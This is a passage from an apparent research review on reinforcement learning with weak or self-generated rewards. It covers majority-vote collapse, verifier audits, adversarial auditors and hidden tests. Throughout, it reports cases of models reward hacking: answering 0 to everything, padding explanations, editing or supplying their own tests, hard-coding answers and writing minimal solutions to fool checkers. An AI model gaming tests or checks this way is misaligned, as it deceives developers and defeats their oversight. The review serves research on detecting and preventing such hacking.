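In the limit, agreement reaches 100% and accuracy on this question falls from 35% to 0. If the right value had started at 45% and the wrong one at 35%, the same training would have raised accuracy from 45% to 100%. Over many questions, the accuracy of a single attempt should therefore approach, but not exceed, the accuracy majority voting had before training.

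One experiment comes close to this prediction. Hwang and Hwang used TTRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems. They picked the problems so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, the accuracy of a single attempt rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, just under the predicted limit of 50%, but the accuracy of the majority answer did not improve.

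In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend the conclusion to other rewards that a model generates for itself, such as its confidence. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means comparing answers with known solutions.) They argue that these methods all amplify preferences the model already has. Training helps when the model's initial confidence matches correctness, but it collapses when pushed beyond what the model knows. In their experiments, every such method eventually failed, whatever the settings. They still consider these rewards useful for test-time training, and suggest using the training step at which a model collapses as a quick test of how well it would respond to reinforcement learning.

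### Collapse in practice

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that prolonged training on self-generated rewards can end in reward hacking and collapse. In their own experiments, Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained several small models on 1,024 questions, using 16 responses for each vote and the first eight of those for the update. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 steps.

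By step 846 the model was answering 0 to every question. Rahman and colleagues print two of its responses. In one, about a sucrose solution made with 100 grams of water, the working correctly arrives at 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, about the maximum speed of a wheel, the working contains the correct formula. Both responses give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward. At least on these two questions, the model could still find the solution but had stopped reporting it, because the vote compares only final answers and 0 is an easy answer to agree on.

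In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every math problem. Their method also considers the reasoning. After each step of a response, it checks whether the model finds that response's final answer more likely than the other answers sampled for the same problem, and it rewards responses that point to their own answer early and consistently. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true labels. But once every response ends in 0, the method has no other answers to compare it with, so every step counts as consistent by definition. They recognize that falling diversity weakens the method's comparison between answers, and they add a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

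Agreement can also stop being informative without such an obvious collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The share of responses that matched the majority quickly reached its ceiling, and accuracy leveled off at around step 125, having risen from 7.5% to 22.1% by the end of training. Training on the true answers reached 62.7%, but this figure is a generous comparison because the model was tested on the same problems and could learn their answers. On MATH-500, where the model started with a higher accuracy of 59.1%, training on the majority answers came much closer to training on the true answers, reaching 80.4% compared with 90.8%.

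Rahman and colleagues likewise found that majority voting produced lasting gains only for a model with extra training on mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model earned more and more reward on math problems while its accuracy fell. The base version of the same model improved under majority voting after further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by fine-tuning on solutions with the full reasoning written out. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect.

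### Why wrong votes can cancel out

In some results, the model does more than grow more confident in the answers it already favors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter math model on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If the model had only settled on its initial majority answer to each question, that accuracy would not have changed. What it learns from one question must therefore be correcting its answers to others.

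Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each update adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters they share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has almost no effect on the model's output for its own question. Wrong labels do harm if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

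To make this precise, they compare the update from majority votes with the update that the true labels would give. The part of the vote update that points in the true direction only changes the size of the step. The part at right angles to it is the misdirection. Its length R, as a fraction of the length of the true update, satisfies

R² = ε · (sₑ/s_g)² · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with wrong labels. The error in one question's update has typical size sₑ, and ρₑ measures how closely these errors align in direction across questions. s_g and ρ_g are the same measures for the true updates.

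Suppose half the labels are wrong, the two typical sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0), the misdirection is 29% of the true update with 256 questions and 10% with 2,560, and it keeps shrinking as the batch grows because unrelated errors average out. If the errors are as well aligned as the true updates (ρₑ = 0.02), the misdirection is 54% with 256 questions and still 50% with 2,560, because a larger batch doesn't average out the error they share.

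The errors from majority voting were almost unrelated across questions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, before training, they were roughly 30 to 60 times less aligned than the true updates. On five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the average true update, within measurement error.

Wilson and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding its rate fixed. They took one set of responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and flipped about 20% of the true rewards. When they chose the flips at random, the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the update from the true rewards stayed at 1, meaning both pointed in the same direction. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by this rule, it was −0.13, so training would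 have moved the model slightly away from correct answers. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the responses, and its update had a cosine of 0.997.

Rahman and colleagues tested a similar error over whole training runs. They replaced some of the correct labels with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models kept their gains on math and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but Llama models got worse starting at 50% corruption.

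Training a model on its majority answers to some questions can correct its majority answers to others. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on other problems, with majority votes as the reward, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance.

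The same experiment shows that training can match the true direction at each step and still fall short of training on true labels. Over all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true ones. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs trained a single model for 20 steps, and other researchers have found that models in its family improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness.

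### What separates success from failure

Together, these results suggest that majority rewards work as long as the model's wrong majority answers are particular to individual questions, so that only correct answers push training in the same direction across questions. The rewards fail when wrong answers to different questions reinforce one another.

Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of this, since one change to the shared parameters raises agreement on every question at once. In a milder case, Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and it ended up answering most of them with the same letter.

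Training repeatedly on the same questions can also make a model's errors more consistent, because when the majority is wrong, each pass pushes the model toward the same wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues used about 5,000 questions in 20 steps, from a collection of about 29,000, so little repetition was needed. With the batches of 64 that Rahman and colleagues describe, 846 steps on 1,024 questions means more than 50 passes over each question. Hwang and Hwang used each of their 128 problems about 25 times, and the accuracy of the majority answer did not improve. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because TTRL, which is meant for training on the test questions themselves, still produced the rise from 66.4% to 85.2% with a model specialized in mathematics. The model's initial accuracy clearly matters too, and no experiment so far has varied repetition alone.

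### When a wrong majority locks in

The table for the 45–35 question follows the average update. Real training votes with small groups, so the right answer may win the first few votes by luck and take the lead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. When two answers are close at the start and the learning steps are small, the runner-up wins with probability

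P(Y > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, ζ is the initial gap ln(p₁/p₂), η is the effective step size and σ is the accumulated noise of the votes. In an illustration with ten possible answers and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the simulated runs.

Smaller steps give the initial leader a better chance, because they average over more votes before the gap grows. If the runner-up wins 30% of the time at some step size, then by the formula it wins about 15% of the time at a quarter of that size. The gap in the 45–35 question is 0.25, so the wrong value is likely, but not certain, to win. The same noise can also make a right answer lose after starting ahead.

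In a real network, changes to the less common answers also affect the gap between the two most common ones. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it in a simulation. For three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, the simulation predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A version of the formula without the coupling predicted poorly.

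The winning answer never changed on the 1,792 questions that had already settled, even though training continued for 300 steps in total. Training questions together made the outcome less predictable. The initial leader won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared parameters, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone. These results cover only single-letter answers, and longer answers may behave differently. For single-letter answers, developers could use the method to find the questions whose outcome is still open and reserve their human labels for those.

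### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

A common response to collapse is to encourage *exploration* by adding a term to the reward or training objective that keeps the policy spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong this term must be in a simplified policy, where a term of strength c pulls the probabilities of n possible answers toward equality. Collapse is the only stable outcome when c is below 1/n. When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy avoids collapse but ends up giving every answer the same probability, so it has no preference among them. Between the two values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.28. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, only changes how fast it collapses.

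A bonus for rare answers does better, since it can leave the leading answer with most of the probability but not all of it. Yet neither method can by itself move a right answer ahead of a wrong one that starts out more probable. Both treat all answers alike, so two answers with equal probability receive equal average updates and remain equal. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to tie with it. But in a smooth process without noise, each state has only one possible past, so tied answers must always have been tied. The right answer can therefore approach the wrong one's probability but never reach it. Sampling noise can reverse the order in a real run, but it favors neither answer. Updates from other questions can also reverse it, but they help only if those questions push toward correct answers.

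Exploration can still keep the right answer among the model's attempts, where another method could find it. In the experiment with 128 problems, between 66% and 79% of the problems that started without a dominant answer had collapsed after 200 steps of ordinary TTRL. With a bonus for rare answers, fewer than 2% had. The right answer appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. But a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it.

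Hwang and Hwang then used a separate reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, to choose one of 32 attempts. The chosen answer was right on 56.9% of the problems with the bonus and 52.6% without it. When the same reward model chose among attempts from the original model, without TTRL, the chosen answer was right on 60.3%.

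## Audits by a stronger verifier

Majority voting rewards a model for agreeing with itself. More often, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, but its verdicts do not show which accepted responses are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training on pass-or-fail rewards.

The reasoning resembles Afrin and Shihab's proof about judges' scores. Even if a developer records every prompt, response, verdict and parameter value during training, the records are statistically identical whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so any alarm computed from them goes off equally often in both cases. A correction based on the records can't guarantee fewer wrong responses without losing correct ones, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted responses would leave the records unchanged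 but turn a helpful correction into a harmful one.

In an *audit*, the developer sends some outputs to a *strong verifier*, which is more accurate but takes more resources to run than the *weak verifier* used for every output. The developer can audit before training, to measure the weak verifier's errors, or during training, to catch the policy exploiting them.

### Auditing a verifier before training

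*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough for a program to compute the true reward exactly. Access rules allow or block requests from software agents based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, so a program can go through them all and find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of one such set that the explanation covers. It deducts points for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

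The researchers then built seven kinds of defective verifier. For example, a sufficiency verifier checks only how far the cited features settle the decision, and an outcome-only verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. They tested the verifiers on prepared explanations of known quality and calculated the *selection error*, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each verifier for 150 steps. Before training, the policy's true score, which is its exact reward on 96 held-out cases, was 0.731.

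| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True score after training (each run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

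Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier reported 0.940 at the end, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

The policy had learned to pad its explanations. In one example it cited eight features where three were enough. The eight include the three, so the sufficiency verifier gives the explanation full marks. If only those three matter, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the exact reward is about 0.55.

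The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every explanation soon stated the right decision. The explanations then usually received equal rewards, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. Defects that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little harm. Training on an outdated copy of the rules gave true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, and using a language model as a judge gave 0.865.

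### Lenient and strict errors

A verifier is *lenient* if it tends to score outputs above their true quality and *strict* if it tends to score them below. Lenient errors are easier to exploit because they can reward something the policy can do more of. For example, citing another feature never makes an explanation less sufficient, so a policy can pad its explanations without lowering their sufficiency score. Strict errors withhold reward from good outputs, which weakens the training signal and may push the policy away from some good work, but they don't inflate the scores of bad outputs.

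The raw damage doesn't show this difference. The verifier that misread 15% of features was strict, yet training on it lowered the true score about as much as training on the sufficiency verifier did, by roughly 0.2 points. Arunkumar and colleagues compare the damage with the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that had any signal. By this measure, lenient verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. The ratio was 3.2 on a second software implementation, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier did less damage there, between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs compared with 0.22 originally. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for that gap.

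For a developer, the more important difference may be how visible the damage is. At the end of training, the verifier that misread 15% of features gave scores of 0.35 and 0.52 in its two runs, low enough to prompt an investigation. The sufficiency verifier gave scores of 0.99 and 1.00 to policies that were about equally damaged.

The prepared explanations included padded ones, so this audit tested the exploit that the policy later used. Auditors may not always think of the right exploit in advance. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied learned checkers that score the steps of a mathematical solution. They searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against a checker with 1.5 billion parameters, the search raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. It failed against a 7-billion-parameter checker from the Qwen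 family, where the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

A policy trained with reinforcement learning got around the Qwen checker, despite its apparent robustness, by writing minimal solutions with little content that could be wrong. Tiwari and colleagues report that policies trained on these checkers reached scores above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of competition problems right. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve very few of the problems, so there was little correct work to reward during training.

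Developers can also audit training data. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this task by reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions that a stronger model had written and that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After further reinforcement learning, several more models cheated, one of them on 96% of problems. Checking the arithmetic directly would have removed the bad examples with almost no effort.

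### Audits of public benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs discussed earlier, came from an audit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated subset of an older benchmark. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

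According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each memorized some of the original fixes. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them it found faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Auditing problems that models fail is a good way to find these strict errors, but it would miss most lenient errors, which appear among accepted solutions. *Checking the Checkers* found lenient errors in the same benchmark by getting known-incorrect fixes past its tests.

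Better tests would not solve contamination, because a memorized fix may be correct and a strong verifier would accept it. But the score no longer measures how well a model solves new problems. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark whose contamination can make competitors look better.

OpenAI has since examined SWE-bench Pro as well. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone doesn't show how much of it came from better programming.

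### Auditing a fraction of the outputs

A policy can find new exploits during training, so an audit of the verifier beforehand may not be enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to use a limited number of strong checks while the policy trains. They call an output a *hack* if it passes the weak verifier and fails the strong one. Each training step goes as follows:

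1. The policy writes a group of responses to each problem.
2. The weak verifier scores every response.
3. The strong verifier checks all the passing responses in the group with the fewest passes, then in the group with the next fewest, until it has used its budget, a set fraction of all passes.
4. Each hack that it catches receives a penalty in place of its reward.
5. Group-relative training then computes each response's advantage and updates the policy.

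The order matters because a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose a group has eight responses, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. To compute the advantage, Li and colleagues use a standard deviation with K − 1 in its denominator, for K responses. With k passes, each pass then has an advantage of √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)):

| Passes in the group of eight | Advantage of each pass |
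|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 |

A hack is strongly reinforced when it is the only pass in its group, and not at all when seven other responses also pass. Auditing a group takes one check by the stronger verifier per pass, so each check prevents the most reinforcement in groups with few passes. A larger share of the passes in these groups may also be hacks, since groups with few passes often come from hard problems. In the first five steps of the main experiment, 55 to 63% of the checks on low-pass groups caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46% on random groups.

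The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a group of eight contains two hacks and six failures, and the strong verifier catches both hacks:

| Reward for a caught hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 0 (the reward for failing) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (reflected penalty) | −1.62 | +0.54 |

If a caught hack earns the same reward as a failure, all eight rewards are equal, so the group contributes nothing to training and makes the policy neither more nor less likely to hack on this problem. The *reflected penalty* instead gives a caught hack a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. This is as far below b as a is above it, which turns the push toward hacks into an equal push away from them.

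Even with this penalty, random audits can fail to deter hacking. If the strong verifier checks each pass with probability 0.33, a hack gets an average reward of 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × (−1) = 0.34, compared with 0 for an honest failure. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, deterrence would require either checking more than half of all passes or, with a third of them checked, a penalty below −2.

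### Results of sampled audits

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode programming problems. The weak verifier lets a response supply its own test function, so a wrong program can pass if the response includes an easy test. The strong verifier runs the problem's real tests. Training started from a model that hacked in about 24% of its responses and continued for 40 steps. Late hacking is the hacking rate over the last ten steps.

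| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Late hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A random 33% of single passes | Reflected penalty | 46–56% |
| About 33%, in random whole groups | Reflected penalty | 36–52% |
| About 33%, low-pass groups first | Reflected penalty | under 0.2% |
| All | Same as a failure | 1–21% |
| All | Reflected penalty | 0% |

When audits started with the low-pass groups, hacking nearly disappeared within about ten steps in each of three runs. This method used about half as many strong checks as the random audits, because the budget was a fraction of all passes and the number of passes fell as hacking disappeared. The programs' accuracy on new problems did not differ measurably between the low-pass and the random group audits.

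Auditing the groups with the fewest passes was not enough without the reflected penalty. In single runs that audited eight groups per step and gave caught hacks the same reward as failed attempts, late hacking was 46% with this choice of groups and 42% with random groups. With the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced late hacking to 0.04%.

The table also shows that hacking can survive even when the strong verifier checks every pass. Some responses supply their own test function and also solve the problem. Rewarding them is correct, but it also reinforces supplying tests, which leads to hacks on harder problems. When caught hacks earned the same reward as failures, between 2% and 43% of responses still supplied their own tests at the end of three runs. With the reflected penalty and a full audit, at most 0.12% did.

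The results were similar on Countdown-Code, with a 3-billion-parameter model and an audit budget of 28% of passes. In one run of each method, late hacking was 0.08% when the audits started with low-pass groups and 50% when they covered random groups. Accuracy on new problems was also 5.3 percentage points higher with the low-pass audits.

A common statistical remedy for sparse random audits is to enlarge each correction so that the average reward equals that of a full audit. In Countdown-Code, this meant a reward of −5.94 for each caught hack instead of −0.8. The larger penalties also suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with low-pass audits. A full audit came within about two points of the low-pass audits' accuracy, so aiming for its average update did not cause the loss. Li and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the corrections and to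 how the audits were allocated.

Moya and colleagues prove that an audit-based correction reduces wrong accepted responses and increases correct ones, at the policy's current state, if the correction outweighs the pressure toward errors from the weak verifier's reward. In the LeetCode experiments, hacking persisted or returned when the correction was too weak to outweigh that pressure. Low-pass audits with a budget of 20% of passes suppressed hacking, but at 10% late hacking was 40% and 45% in two runs. A much heavier penalty at the 10% budget kept hacking low for about 15 steps before it returned.

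Li and colleagues could often predict these outcomes by adding up the advantages that hacks would receive under each audit design at the start of training. In 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded predictions in advance, the sign of the total correctly predicted whether hacking would be suppressed. The size of the total was less informative. One design improved the total but did worse in actual training.

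Moya and colleagues' own method keeps the weak verifier's reward and adds a separate correction based on the audits. It reduced the number of incorrect responses that were accepted in their experiments, including one with a language model. When Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code, hacking rose to 65%. They ran this adaptation only once, and it lacks the original method's theoretical guarantees.

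### When the strong verifier has blind spots

All these results assume that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. Li and colleagues did not test an imperfect strong verifier. They also use the strong verifier to define what counts as a hack, so a LeetCode program that passes the full test suite but fails on some untested input counts as correct. The near-zero hacking rates therefore exclude any hacks that the full suite misses.

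If the strong verifier checks every pass but randomly misses each hack with probability m, a hack earns m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1 on average with the reflected penalty. This is less than a failure earns as long as m is below one half, so random misses below that rate would be tolerable. But training shifts the policy toward the kinds of hacks that the strong verifier misses.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains five failures and three hacks, and the strong verifier can catch only two of the hacks. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of 1.21. If the audit gives the two caught hacks the reflected penalty, the third hack's advantage rises to 1.76. If it gives them a reward of zero instead, the third hack becomes the only pass, and its advantage rises to 2.47. A correct answer in the third hack's place would benefit equally, which is how an audit helps good work. But because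 the strong verifier can't distinguish this hack from a correct answer, the audit also increases the reinforcement of hacks that the verifier misses.

The *capability gap* is how far the policy exceeds the checker at the task being checked. As it grows, the auditor will probably fail to recognize more of the wrong outputs the policy can produce. On problems the policy can't solve honestly, these unrecognized errors may be the only outputs that still earn reward. The number of caught hacks may then fall to zero, just as it would if the policy had become honest. Moya and colleagues' proof applies again here, with the weak and strong verifiers treated as one combined verifier. Their joint verdicts cannot show which of the outputs that pass both are wrong. Running more strong checks doesn't help if the auditor cannot recognize any of the errors it missed.

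A policy can defeat a checker larger than itself, as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen checker shows. But not every checker becomes less reliable as the policy improves. In Countdown-Code, evaluating an arithmetic expression is equally easy whatever wrote it, provided that the policy cannot tamper with the check. A strong verifier's safety depends on how it reaches its verdicts, and being larger or more expensive is not enough to make it safe.

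### An auditor trained against a hacker

An auditor could also learn from a policy trained to evade it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to score highly on a fixed reward model while evading detection by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is R + λ log A, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, where R is the reward model's score and λ sets the weight on evasion. The Auditor is trained on the Hacker's new outputs and on earlier ones it failed to detect.

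The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R × A^γ, with γ equal to 2 or 3 depending on the task. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps only 4%. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Behavior | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward with Auditor |
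|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Exploiting visible tests in programming tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The Auditor also did better than an ensemble of reward models, under which the policy exploited programming tests 40.6% of the time. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs instead gave a rate of 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues' explanation is that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor keeps monitoring throughout training.

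That explanation doesn't fit the method, because the Auditor stops learning once the new policy starts training. The gated reward is then a fixed function of the response, like a retrained reward model's score, and a policy can search for its errors in the same way. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand this search because it has faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training exerts milder pressure. Some of their evidence supports this. In the training runs they show, true performance kept improving or stayed close to the gated reward. Strengthening the Hacker's incentive to evade detection, λ, also produced a better Auditor, with diminishing returns. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the later policy's rate of exploiting programming tests from 29.6% to 18.4%, but raising it to 1.0 lowered the rate only to 17.5%.

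Auditors have not been tested against a policy that finds a kind of exploit the Hacker missed. The closest evidence comes from testing Auditors on tasks they weren't trained on. The researchers measured how often an Auditor gives a genuine response a higher probability than an exploit, where chance is 50%. An Auditor trained on programming achieved 84% on programming exploits, but the figure was only 55 to 62% when Auditors were trained on programming and tested on another task, or vice versa. Even on familiar programming tasks, policies trained with the Auditor exploited the tests in 16 to 22% of cases across three models, compared with about 4% before reinforcement learning.

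## Hidden tests and how fast they wear out

An audit that changes the reward also pushes the policy toward whatever the auditor misses. Developers can avoid this by using a *held-out test*, whose content and results they hide from the policy and from the procedure that trains it. The policy then can't learn to pass by trial and error. But developers still use the results to decide which model to keep or what to try next, and each decision reveals a little information about the test.

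### Selecting with a test or training on it

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer could train a model without using the test, run the test at the end, and start again with another method if the model fails. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

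The developer could instead penalize failures during training. Suppose a small change to the parameters can make a misaligned model pass the test while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change, so nearly every model will pass and only about 10% of them will be aligned, the same share as without the test. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. The guess reflects a general risk that training against a monitor will remove the signs of misbehavior without removing the misbehavior.

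Selection helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The calculation also assumes that each method has an independent chance of working. But the same research community devises them all, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the methods work and an even chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no method works, which lowers the overall chance that the passing model is aligned to 35%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has a 19% chance of being aligned.

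Some tests are still better used for training than for selection. Training on a test can change both the prior odds that a model is aligned and the ratio of the two pass rates, which are the two factors in Bayes' rule. In the original example, the odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so half the models that pass are aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1, and training does better than selection only if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a share above 25% is enough. Training might achieve this if it applies the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its goals are still forming.

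Selection also costs more. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs, on average, to get one that does. A developer who can afford only one run may have to use the model even if it fails, and then the share of aligned models matters more than the accuracy of the test.

Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing methods at random until one passes. This is more efficient, but it also turns selection into a search. In ordinary machine learning, this kind of search can overfit to the test data, though much less than training on that data does.

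### Hidden tests from the same suite

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs, and developers usually judge their work with automatic tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them, so it could easily cheat. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

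On 145 of the problems, the agents hard-coded answers in at most 2.1% of their solutions. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. On those nine, the agents hard-coded answers in two to four cases.

Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to inspect a solution, but it does not prove cheating.

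The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a heuristic that passed all the visible and hidden tests. A typical heuristic solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. If 0 is the right answer to nearly every large input in the suite, randomly splitting the suite into visible and hidden tests gives both sets the same weakness. Keeping the hidden tests more secret would not have helped, because the agents had learned nothing about them.

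Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to read the solutions and look for cheating. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hack, and hidden tests added little to what it found. But the researchers could not check every solution by hand, so these figures would leave out any hack that got past every detector. Language-model judges have done worse on larger programs. Hidden tests are cheaper to run, and an agent can't influence them by planting instructions in its code.

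When the researchers tested more models with the same agent software, Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less often as they became more capable. Because the problems stayed the same, the stronger models may still hack on harder problems that they can't solve honestly.

### Hidden tests of a different kind

A hidden test can catch more if it is a different kind of test from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks for agents, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones check combinations of features that the written specification already requires. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test checks all three in one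 query. A reference program passes both sets of tests.

Across about 2,000 runs, agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, whatever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Longer programs also tended to have more large gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program length, although length was only a rough predictor.

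The smaller gaps are evidence against a simple version of the argument that stronger optimizers defeat checks more thoroughly. Both weak and strong models could satisfy the visible tests, but the stronger ones were also better at building what the tests were supposed to measure. Their visible scores were therefore more accurate, even though the tests had not improved.

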